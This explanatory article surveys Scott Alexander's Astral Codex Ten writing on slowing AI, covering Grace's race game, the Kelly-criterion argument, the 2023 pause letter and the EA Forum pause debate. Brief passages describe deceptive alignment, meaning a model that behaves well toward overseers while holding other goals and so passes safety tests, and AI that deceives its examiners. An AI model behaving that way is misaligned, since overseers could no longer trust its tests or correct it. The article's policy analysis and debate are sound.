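# Astral Codex Ten on AI pauses, California's SB 1047 and AI regulation

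## The blog, its author and the terms of the debate

Astral Codex Ten is a blog by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, that covers medicine, science, politics and other subjects. Since 2022 Alexander has also used it to argue about whether AI companies should slow down, whether governments should make them, and what a sensible law would look like. His position has changed over that time. In August 2022 he set out the case against trying to slow AI. By late 2026 his first choice was a mutual pause agreed to by everyone, including governments, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). The blog also carried supporters' account of the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

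Scott Alexander writes under his first and middle names; his surname is Siskind. He was born in 1984, studied philosophy, earned a medical degree in Ireland in 2012 and did his residency in Michigan, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Scott Alexander*. He first became known on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and launched his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013.

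Alexander took down all 1,557 posts on Slate Star Codex in June 2020. In a notice of 23 June, Alexander (2020) explained that a *New York Times* reporter was planning a mostly friendly article about the blog but intended to print his surname. He feared for his job and did not want patients who searched for him to find his daily opinions. He then left his job, made his name public himself, and started again in January 2021 as Astral Codex Ten on the newsletter platform Substack. The old posts are back online.

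The blog's readership is hard to estimate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Still Alive*, Alexander says 513,000 people read the deletion notice. That is the largest figure on record, but it reflects interest in the scandal more than the blog's regular audience. His appeals for subscribers are a better guide. According to Astral Codex Ten's *2023 subscription drive free unlocked*, thousands of people paid for subscriptions at the January 2021 launch, and several hundred of them lapsed a year later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Subscrive Drive 2024 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2024), he reported gaining about 20,000 unpaid subscribers a year and losing about 500 paid ones on net. He put that loss at roughly 10% a year, which would imply about 5,000 paying readers, though both figures are round. Astral Codex Ten's *Subscrive Drive '25 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2025) reports that the decline in paid subscriptions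 began in 2022 and was levelling out.

None of this means that fewer people were reading. Almost everything on the blog is free, Alexander had Substack remove the pop-ups asking people to subscribe, and the free list was growing quickly. The blog's 2022 survey had 7,341 respondents, which gives a minimum for the number of committed readers.

Who those readers are probably matters more for AI policy. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has praised the blog. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, an essay written to disagree with Alexander, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) ranks him among his top five heroes since his teenage years. Such praise does not show whether these or similar readers ever turned a post into policy.

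### What Alexander brings to the argument

Alexander is not an AI researcher. He has never worked in the tech industry, as he notes in *Statement on New York Times Article*, and he thinks people in tech took to his blog because he wrote about scientific progress and especially AI, which he was doing years before ChatGPT. His 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes situations in which people following their own incentives leave everyone worse off, and it treats the danger from AI as one of them. A race between AI companies, each afraid to slow down alone, closely fits this description.

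In October 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. That is a personal judgement with no model behind it, but it is not eccentric. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He uses the survey to rebut the charge that AI companies talk up the danger to win rules that shut out their competitors. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had supported Alexander against the *Times* in 2020, doubts that AI is so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the topic dishonourable.

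Alexander's fear of AI gives him a reason to want it regulated, but he also distrusts regulators. He says that the US Food and Drug Administration's delays in approving medicines have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. He claims that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was created in 1975, and attributes this to the commission blocking new plants, although Three Mile Island had a partial meltdown under its oversight in 1979. He adds that San Francisco's housing regulators approve so little that homes cost millions. He then gives the reply made by supporters of AI regulation, which is that agencies like these err in a predictable direction, stopping good things along with bad ones. Such an agency would do far more harm than good if the worst that AI can do is produce more spam, but it starts to look attractive if AI might kill everyone.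 The same low opinion of regulators can therefore support either side, depending on how large one thinks the danger is. In 2023 Alexander concluded that he did not entirely trust the government to regulate AI but would look at what it proposed before rejecting it.

In *What is Astral Codex Ten?*, Alexander traces the blog to the rationalist community, a mostly online subculture that tries to reason better using probability theory and cognitive science, and that took up the dangers of AI early. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. When Rethink Charity asked effective altruists in 2017 how they first heard of the movement, Slate Star Codex came fourth. In 2025 Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop between 2025 and 2027, with the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo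 and others. Many of the proposals he reviews come from these circles, and it makes sense to read him as a well-informed member of one camp who is unusually willing to set out the other camps' arguments.

### Training, compute and alignment

The models at issue are mostly large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such a model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Developers find good values for the parameters by training the model. The computer starts with random values, has the model predict the next fragment of some text, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Programmers don't write the resulting abilities by hand, so developers have to test a finished model to find out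 what it can do.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of the kind this process consists of. (Confusingly, FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations *per second*, the speed of a chip.) Training compute is the total number of FLOPs that go into a model, and a common rule of thumb estimates it as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of training text.

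Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments of text takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. The figure of 10^26 FLOPs, which recurs in proposals for regulation, is about 16 times larger. Thirty thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take a little over three months to reach it. Lawmakers like the measure because a company can estimate it before training starts and because only a few companies can afford that much computation. But the danger depends on what the trained model can do, which the amount of computation doesn't directly measure.

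A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time, so the threshold rises as models improve. In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, a typical definition was any model trained with more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4. By 2026, GPT-4 was no longer a frontier model.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes it as an unsolved technical problem. The possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well towards people who have power over it while holding different goals, makes regulation harder because such a system would pass its safety tests. Alexander uses "AI safety" to mean long-term concern about alignment and hostile superintelligence, as distinct from "AI ethics" issues such as bias and intellectual property. He gives this definition at the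 start of his 2025 post on China, which Jeremiah reads aloud in the *Astral Codex Ten Podcast*.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that refuses dangerous requests. Anyone who has the model's weights, or parameters, can use it to undo that. Users of a closed model do not have the weights. They send their questions to the company's servers, and the company can cut them off. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer can neither recall the copies nor see what people do with them. Open weights help researchers and small firms, but they complicate any safety law because it is unclear who should be responsible for the harm when a stranger has altered the model.

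### The policy tools

In a voluntary pause, companies stop some of their work without being legally required to. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called for one in its March 2023 open letter. A company can also make its pause conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a version in which one leading lab announces that it has stopped training frontier models, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. Irving was criticizing Alexander, who had attacked a cruder strategy of quitting or stopping at once and raising the alarm. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander still supports a global pause and objects to campaigners who push mainly or only for unilateral stopping. In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander's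 second choice is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves.

A treaty binds states. In the version that participants in the 2023 debate broadly had in mind, governments would ban models above some level of compute, track the specialised chips needed to train them, and refuse to sell those chips to countries that didn't join. The treaty would work only if each side could check that the other was complying.

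Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's permission before going ahead, as with a new drug. A testing duty is lighter. The developer must check for dangerous abilities, for example by asking the model to break into computers or copy itself, but doesn't need official approval unless the law also requires it. MacCarthy and Beier point out that in the summer of 2026 badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States, all before the companies had released the models to the public. A licensing or testing rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent these attacks.

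Disclosure duties require a company to tell the public or the government about such things as its safety plan, test results or accidents. They don't forbid anything, and they rely on someone acting on the information. Liability lets victims or the state sue after damage has occurred. It leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows its product best, and gives it a financial reason to choose well. Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, and human extinction would leave no one to compensate.

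### The posts, and whose views they contain

Readers can easily mistake opinions Alexander is reporting for his own, as in *Pause For Thought*. Its first two parts summarise a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, including the researcher Nora Belrose's long list of ways a pause could backfire. Alexander gives his own views in the third part, then prints emailed replies from three participants. One of them, the protest organiser Holly Elmore, complains that he took the distinction between a "mere" pause and a regulatory one too much from the opponents of pausing.

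The October 2024 post on the defeat of SB 1047 needs still more care because it is testimony from one side, edited by Alexander. *SB 1047*, an online index of the blog, reproduces the passage in which he says that he has a personal connection to just one part of the story and that the rest comes from anonymous sources who supported the bill. Alexander also collects some readers' comments in follow-up posts, several of which appear in Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) under the title "Highlights From The Comments". These comments are evidence of what some readers thought, not of his own position.

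The main posts, in order of date, are these:

- August 2022, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* Alexander explains why people who feared AI mostly did not try to hold it back.
- October 2023, *Pause For Thought*. A review of the pause proposals, followed by his own cautious support for some of them.
- May 2024, *Asterisk/Zvi On California's AI Bill*. An explainer on SB 1047 and the objections to it.
- October 2024, *SB 1047: Our Side Of The Story*. The bill's supporters give their account of the political fight and the veto.
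- 2025, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. His argument that safety rules would cost the United States little of its lead.
- Spring 2026, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. His case for a pause agreed with China.
- Autumn 2026, *Against SURA*, published on LessWrong. His attack on the "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" strategy, which drew the replies from Mowshowitz, Irving and Buterin.

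## The 2022 argument against slowing AI and the pause letter of 2023

Astral Codex Ten's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, from August 2022, compared AI safety to a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon, Shell, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club all went to the same parties. Two of the biggest AI safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two companies doing most to make AI powerful. Yet many people in the field believed that AI could end the world, that nobody knew how to align it, and that the best hope was to delay it until somebody did. The question readers asked Alexander most often about AI safety was why these people didn't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He was thinking of some coldness towards friends who took jobs building stronger systems, or a campaign for burdensome regulation, not anything violent or illegal.

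He begins his answer by noting that people worried about AI had founded the leading companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His co-founder Demis Hassabis had talked of pausing when superintelligence came close. Researchers who left OpenAI to be even more careful had founded Anthropic, which raised $580 million, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists.

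A shaming campaign would therefore do the most damage to the companies that responded to shame. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, the lead would pass to firms just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, that cared less about safety. Alexander described the choice as one between OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook building it in 2044. He admitted that he had made the years up, and that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060, which would leave enough time for a revolution in alignment. This admission weakens his argument, because thirty extra years might be worth having a careless developer even if four are not, and he had no estimate of the gap.

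A law would at least bind careful and careless companies alike. Alexander imagined labour unions, civil libertarians and conservatives who dislike technology joining to support one. He also imagined the big companies welcoming rules that let only three of them do the research, slowly. As a "sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea, but he would have accepted it. But American law doesn't reach China, so he added a third option to his list, in which China gets superintelligence in 2048. An agreement with China sounded very hard to him, but when AI policy people asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, he conceded the point.

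He also wanted to keep the goodwill of the companies, which paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Most future safety researchers would have to come from among ordinary AI researchers, who might start to see the safety movement the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He called the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim".

Early in the post, Alexander granted that the European Union's ban on genetically modified organisms and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. But he worried that a slowdown would stop the wrong people. He had no better plan, and he reported that specialists in AI policy didn't seem to have one either.

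### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2022) answered at length in December 2022, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, thought her colleagues were applying a double standard, because they worked hard on alignment despite its enormous difficulty but changed the subject when slowing down looked difficult. She guessed that some attempts to slow AI would be worthwhile, but argued mainly that people should think about it.

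She attacked the idea of a race with a small game. Building powerful AI costs a country 1 unit, and a country that builds alone takes 10 units from its rival. There is also a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs each side 10. The average results, yours first and your rival's second, are:

| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
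| You refrain | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

In an ordinary arms race, each side does best to build no matter what the other does. With AI, each side does best to match the other, so if both can see that the other is holding back, neither has a reason to start.

Grace stressed that her numbers were made up, and the result does depend on them. Call the chance of disaster *d* and its cost to each side *L*. Building alone then beats mutual restraint only when

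*d* < 9 / (10 + *L*).

With her figure of *L* = 10, the threshold is 45%, so someone who put the danger at one in three, as Alexander did the following spring, should still race. But *L* = 10 treats the destruction of everything as no worse than losing to a rival. If destruction is ten times worse than losing, the threshold falls to about 8%. The result therefore depends heavily on how bad it would be for the other side to win, a question Alexander took up a few months later. If the rival is already building, though, joining in remains the better choice until *d* reaches 90%, whatever the value of *L*, so the game supports an agreement much more strongly than it supports stopping alone.

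Grace also built a more elaborate model in which one side can benefit from stopping unilaterally. One side puts everything into speed, and the other side's safety research is half as useful to its opponent as to itself. With a 7% chance that an unaligned AI causes doom, plus some smaller risks, the second side does best by putting all its effort into safety and giving up any chance of winning, because it gains more from making the likely winner safer than from winning recklessly itself. This result depends mostly on the assumption that a reckless rival would use the research.

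On feasibility, she pointed out that societies routinely hold back valuable technologies. Her examples include human cloning, geoengineering and strep A vaccines, for which human trials were banned from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have often been similarly cautious without a treaty. This is good evidence against the claim that economic pressure always overcomes caution, but weaker evidence about AI, because few governments ever thought that cloning would decide the balance of power.

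Grace objected to describing a call for caution as a betrayal of friendship with the labs. She argued that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that many of them take the risk seriously. If people fear that the companies will retaliate, she said, they should say so without using moral language. She added that plenty of people outside the safety community could do the campaigning. She also disputed the assumption that Americans can influence only America. She had written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred wrote back, much as Americans would. And if the United States would slow down were it not for China, she argued, China was well placed to propose that both countries do so.

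Her weakest answer is about the careful companies. She guessed that convincing the ten most important lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown, but said she had little evidence for it. She also argued that it does no good for the careful team to win if it doesn't know how to make its AI safe. That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks alignment is far from solved, but it doesn't answer Alexander's narrower point that public shame works best on the companies that are already the most careful.

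### Staking everything

Alexander's low opinion of regulators raised the question of why he should trust caution about AI when their caution had done so much harm elsewhere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had drawn a comparison with nuclear power. The campaigners who opposed it in the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were saving the world, but they left it burning more coal and oil.

In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, from March 2023, Alexander agreed about nuclear power. He thought technology in general was a great bet, even counting the inventions that went wrong. But a sensible gambler never stakes everything on one bet, however good, and he thought building a technology that could destroy the world meant staking everything.

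The title refers to the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of your money to stake on a favourable bet that you can repeat. If you double your stake with probability *p* and lose it otherwise, the rule is to stake a fraction 2*p* − 1 of what you have. At *p* = 0.9, that is 80%.

Over ten rounds, a gambler who stakes everything each time must win all ten to have any money left, and the chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The winners have 1,024 times what they started with, so the average over all outcomes is about 357 times the original money, though about 65% of these gamblers have nothing. The Kelly gambler has a lower average, about 141 times, but the typical result, nine wins and one loss, is nearly 40 times the original money. After fifty rounds, only about one in 200 of the gamblers who stake everything has any money left. If a civilisation loses a round, nobody is left to invent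 anything else.

Several of Astral Codex Ten's readers thought that Alexander had misused the Kelly rule. He had assumed, for the sake of argument, that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, and one reader answered that on that assumption you should stake everything each time. The Kelly rule instead maximises the logarithm of wealth. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the rule, taken literally, forbids any chance of extinction, even one in a billion. One reader asked whether physicists should therefore stop looking for new particles in case they destroy the universe. So the rule alone can't show that AI is different; that depends on the size of the risk. Ten bets that are each 99% safe leave about a 90% chance of survival, and many people would take those odds for a cure for most diseases.

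Other readers challenged the odds directly. One wrote that opponents of nuclear power would have claimed much the same odds that Alexander was claiming for AI. Another said that refusing AI also bets everything, since it leaves civilisation to face its other dangers without help. A third pointed out that AI research consists of many small projects, which fits the Kelly rule's advice to bet a little, see what happens, and bet more if it goes well. That would be the best policy if small failures reliably came before large ones. Alexander's side worries most about the possibility of deceptive alignment, which would break that sequence.

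### The pause letter

The argument reached the newspapers two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered every key developer, and a government moratorium if the companies refused. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

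More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it a week later, and the count eventually reached 31,810. The copy posted to the Effective Altruism Forum as *FLI open letter* names the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the politician Andrew Yang. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) admits that pranksters added false names after the letter leaked early. It suggests that a limit on training compute could define "more powerful than GPT-4". It also concedes that the reforms the institute wanted would take longer than six months, and argues that six months is too short for other countries to catch up.

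Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, refused to sign because it asked for too little, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On the FLI Open Letter*. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* covers complaints from researchers whose work the letter cites. Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, found Yudkowsky's position consistent and the signatories' position confusing. Yudkowsky could at least say that it would be safe to resume once people understood AI well enough to explain mathematically why it would do no harm.

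No leading lab announced a pause. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". In May he signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). The statement did not call on anyone to stop any AI work.

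Alexander probably did not sign the pause letter, though the only evidence is his silence. The *FLI* entry in the online index of his blog lists two posts that mention the Future of Life Institute, from April and October 2023. In both, he discusses the signatories as an outsider would and doesn't mention signing.

Alexander was not impressed by the proposal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For April 2023* (2023), he noted that nobody had explained what six months would achieve, and that OpenAI, the company most likely to train a bigger model in that time, had already said it wasn't planning to. He thought the letter was a compromise among people who disliked the pace of AI for different reasons, vague enough for all of them to sign. He joked that a letter reading "AI BAD" would have worked as well, except that people would have taken it less seriously. He was more sympathetic to this kind of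 document in 2025, when the institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence. Critics again complained of missing details, and Alexander defended the value of statements of consensus, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

### The quarrel with Tyler Cowen

The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, thought the whole debate rested on false confidence. Nobody foresaw at the outset what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and Cowen held that nobody can foresee what AI will bring either. He also thought that people who argue about AI for long enough talk themselves into gloom, because destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything works together. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many. In his view, societies have done well by going ahead with inventions they didn't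 understand, and should do so again.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander reduced Cowen's argument to two steps: we have no idea what will happen, therefore it will be fine. He considered three assumptions that might connect them and objected to each. The first was that inventions have a good record, since none has killed everyone. Alexander answered that one could equally say that more intelligent species have a record of replacing their predecessors, and that Cowen had given no reason to prefer the first comparison. The second was that extinction is just one of a hundred possible outcomes. Alexander replied that, by this reasoning, an approaching alien starship would become safer as people thought of more things the aliens might want. The third was that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it, which he compared to how some doctors had reasoned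 about the new coronavirus in early 2020.

Alexander estimated a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, which was higher than his October estimate, and challenged Cowen to name a figure. He also suggested that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same problem he had just found with counting scenarios, because three mutually exclusive outcomes can't each have a 50% chance.

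Alexander was right that uncertainty alone doesn't make anything safe. But Cowen can be read as saying that long chains of argument about unprecedented events deserve little trust, and that a good general habit should override them. Mowshowitz, in a comment on his own *Response to Tyler Cowen*, took Cowen to be arguing against giving weight to any *particular* risk, and called Alexander's reply less polite than his own. Alexander never answers Cowen's point about gloom, which might well apply to people who have spent years discussing extinction. But Cowen's historical evidence is flawed too, because only a species that has survived all its inventions so far can look back on them.

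### Whether there was a race to lose

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (April 2023), Alexander returned to his strongest 2022 objection to slowing AI. He pointed out that Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. He said much the same of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different, he thought, because a country either had them or didn't, but he expected AI to be more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has a slightly worse version.

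He allowed one large exception, for an AI that could improve itself from roughly human ability to godlike power overnight. In that case, a six-month lead might decide everything. Alexander doubted this would happen, since progress depended heavily on computing power. If it did, nobody would have time to correct the AI between one stage and the next, so the winner would probably lose control of it too. He concluded that people who wanted to skip safety work to beat China were being inconsistent, because second place is tolerable if AI is an ordinary technology, and alignment matters more than speed if it isn't.

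In a long note, he went further and said that even if a rapid takeoff somehow went well, he didn't much mind whether Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg ended up in charge, because there would be so much wealth that any ruler who wasn't a sadist could let everyone live well. In terms of Grace's game, he was saying that extinction is vastly worse than losing, which is the condition under which her case for restraint works. This is also the most speculative part of the post. Anyone who expects a dictator with that much power to stay a dictator has reason to consider losing far worse than he did.

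Many of Astral Codex Ten's readers disputed the history. One argued that the United States won the car race and kept its advantage from about 1900 into the 1960s, through both world wars, and that Germany fought the second with more horses than trucks. Others replied that Germany was short of oil and had a smaller industrial base, so an early technical lead would not have saved it. The exchange shows that Alexander's two-way choice leaves out a technology that falls well short of godlike but still gives one country a military advantage for decades, the case that worries many people in government. He didn't deal with this case properly until 2025, when he tried to measure the American lead.

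### What had moved by April 2023

Alexander's views changed most on what was politically possible. In the April links post, he wrote that people in AI safety had assumed their fears sounded too strange for ordinary politics, and that governments would listen only after a disaster, such as an AI destroying a city. Instead, OpenAI released a very good chatbot, and tens of thousands of people signed a letter. He said this surprised him and he was changing his mind. He didn't credit Grace for the change, though he had cited her survey of AI researchers when arguing against Cowen.

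He also took the objection about China less seriously. In August he had called it "the biggest problem", but now he thought people brought it up without thinking it through. He was less worried about handing the lead to careless companies, too. He still wanted those who cared about alignment to get there first if someone worked out how to align AI, but since nobody had, he called the matter academic. He had once worried about offending the labs, but he ended his reply to Cowen by joking that only a "plucky coalition of obstructionists" and overactive regulators could save the world.

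He had also become more definite about what he wanted, which was ten or twenty years of very slow progress, with a lot of money going into alignment, before going ahead with AI. He opposed a permanent ban because he thought a world without AI was heading for other catastrophes and that AI might end most present problems. In 2022 he had cited nuclear power and genetic modification as proof that regulation could stop an industry, but by April 2023 he was citing nuclear power and genetic engineering as warnings, because he had begun to worry that a campaign against AI might succeed too well.

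## The October 2023 review of pause proposals

By mid-September 2023, the six months the open letter had asked for were almost over. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Effective Altruism Forum, invited eleven people to debate there whether anyone should keep pushing for a pause. They included Belrose, from the open-source AI group EleutherAI; Matthew Barnett, from the research group Epoch AI; David Manheim, a policy researcher; Rob Bensinger, from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Elmore. Alexander's job was to read everything and write the summary.

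In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Alexander complained that most participants had posted a manifesto and left. The exception was the long argument under Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), which has 167 comments in EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. Manheim's post, which opened the debate on the same day, has 10. The participants all feared AI, but some much more than others, and Belrose put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1 to 2%. Alexander sorted the proposals into five kinds: a simple pause, a surgical pause, a regulatory pause, a total stop and no pause at all.

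### Six months for everyone

The open letter asked for a simple pause. Many participants had signed the letter, but the organisers couldn't find one who would argue for that kind of pause. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months of preparation before training their next big model anyway, so the pause would have stopped very little. Alexander thought it could also do harm in two ways.

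One risk of a pause is compute overhang. AI improves partly because people find better algorithms and partly because chips get faster and cheaper. A ban on large training runs does almost nothing to slow chipmakers, so the model a company could train for a given sum keeps getting more powerful during the ban. When the ban ends, all the companies rush to use the new chips, and abilities that would have grown in small steps arrive in one large step. Small steps are safer because researchers can study what goes wrong in each model while it is still simple enough to fix.

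The size of the jump would depend on the length of the pause. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, which gives a 16-fold improvement after ten years and 256-fold after twenty. At the same rate, six months adds only about 15%. Algorithms would also keep improving. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) cites a rough estimate that the computation needed for a given performance in computer vision halved every nine months. If that rate held for all AI and continued through the pause, hardware and algorithms together would give a little less than a doubling in six months. This estimate leaves out any chips that companies might stockpile. Even so, overhang looks like a serious objection to a ten-year pause that ends overnight, but a fairly weak one to the six-month pause in the open letter.

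A longer pause could end in stages, though Belrose doubted that governments would manage a careful schedule. She added that the chips available for training would still improve faster during the phase-out than if there had been no pause. The other remedy is to pause hardware as well. Shortly after Alexander's review appeared, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described an ideal pause in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that would also cover major advances in algorithms and production of the chips most useful for large training runs. That would shrink the overhang but be politically harder, because the same kinds of chips go into consumer electronics and scientific computing.

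The second harm is lost lead time. If America pauses for six months and China doesn't, China catches up by six months. Careful companies would lose lead time in the same way, as Alexander had argued in 2022. He named one benefit of a pause, more time to work out how to control AI and prepare society for it, but he thought the other proposals made better use of that time.

### Pausing at the last moment

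A surgical pause happens just before dangerous AI arrives, because researchers learn more about alignment when they have more advanced models to experiment on. It lasts only as long as the lead over rivals allows. In Alexander's example, the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind. He wrote that the West should then pause for 1.9999 years, which gives it the most time for safety work while still letting it finish first. A leading lab could also do this alone by using up its own lead, and OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised something similar. Alexander found these promises believable to varying degrees.

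A surgical pause would be hard to time if nobody knows when dangerous AI is close or how big the lead is. Alexander admitted that the idea was more a plea to be strategic than a worked-out plan. One participant, an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab, proposed using tests to set the timing. A company would have to stop once its model could do most of what it needed to copy itself and survive without human help. This replaces a guess about dates with a measurement, but it works only if the tests detect the danger in time.

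Alexander's example annoyed one reader of the EA Forum's copy, probably Oliver Sourbut, whose post *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?* is on the Forum's list for the debate. The reader accepted that Alexander was partly paraphrasing other people, but called his remarks about China thoughtless. The reader asked why China was the example of a bad actor when Meta's leaders were dismissing AI risk as pseudoscience and some people in San Francisco openly wanted AI to replace humanity. The reader also argued that companies, not governments, were building advanced AI, and that the Chinese government had done more to regulate it than the American one. If the AI could kill everyone, the reader saw no advantage in being on the side that built it first, and thought the pause should last until the AI was safe.

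This last point exposes a gap in the formula, which bases the length of the pause on the rival's progress but not on progress in alignment. Under the formula, the leader would build the system after two years even if nobody had learned how to control it. That makes sense only if the rival is certain to build it otherwise, a case in which joining in was also the better choice in Grace's game. If both sides might agree to stop, the leader should use those two years to negotiate.

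Zach Stein-Perlman, a participant from Grace's group AI Impacts, explained why he wanted to stay ahead of China in an email that Astral Codex Ten printed. He wanted few leading labs, on friendly terms and preferably all in one country, because they would find it easier to avoid racing near the end. His main worry wasn't that Chinese labs had worse values or were less careful. He also said a pause could go wrong if the United States noticed China catching up and ended the pause early, which would release the compute overhang just when a race was starting.

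### Waiting for a regulator, or stopping altogether

Under a regulatory pause, work on frontier models stops until there is an agency able to evaluate them. Manheim and Thomas Larsen, of the Center for AI Policy, proposed versions of this. In Manheim's version, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the agency would resemble the US Food and Drug Administration. It would approve small models and minor new uses of existing ones with little scrutiny, and test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Countries that neither set up their own regulators nor cooperated with this one would face measures such as limits on chip exports.

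Alexander thought such an arrangement might last longer than an outright ban, because many industries stay heavily regulated forever and only a few libertarians complain. It is a poor choice for anyone who expects AI to become good at deceiving its examiners, or dangerous enough to do harm from inside the test environment, which leaves them with a total stop. Alexander linked this view with Bensinger and saw it in the background of Elmore's case for taking the issue to the public. Elmore thought effective altruists relied too much on talking to companies and officials when polls showed most people already wanted AI to slow down. She was leading protests outside Meta's San Francisco office. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with Manheim that the immediate need was a multilateral pause on large training runs, so the two camps differed less about what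 to do first than about what the pause should lead to.

A total stop would have to deal with countries that refused to join. Denying them chips would slow them down until they could make good enough chips of their own. After that, Alexander thought, stopping them would take either a diplomatic miracle or coercion. He mentioned Israel's covert efforts against Iran's nuclear programme as a model that fell short of open war, but he thought that great powers doing this to each other would risk a wider conflict. Meanwhile, training would keep getting cheaper. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes to ban models with more than 10^12 parameters or 10^25 FLOPs of training compute, along with any others likely to surpass GPT-4. It would enforce the ban by tracking chips, inspecting data centres, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers. But Barnett reckoned from estimates of the human brain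 that about 10^24 FLOPs should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That is a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and that much compute cost around $1 million in 2023. A fixed limit would therefore eventually fail to prevent human-level AI, and a limit lowered to keep up would in time cover ordinary computers. Alexander tried an online forecasting tool that predicted transformative AI in 2040. When he assumed drastic restrictions on computing power, the latest date he could get was 2070.

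### Belrose's case against any pause

Belrose objected that the world would never agree to a proper global pause, so any actual pause would cover only some Western countries while other countries kept developing AI. She also thought a global pause would be bad if it did happen, because the power needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

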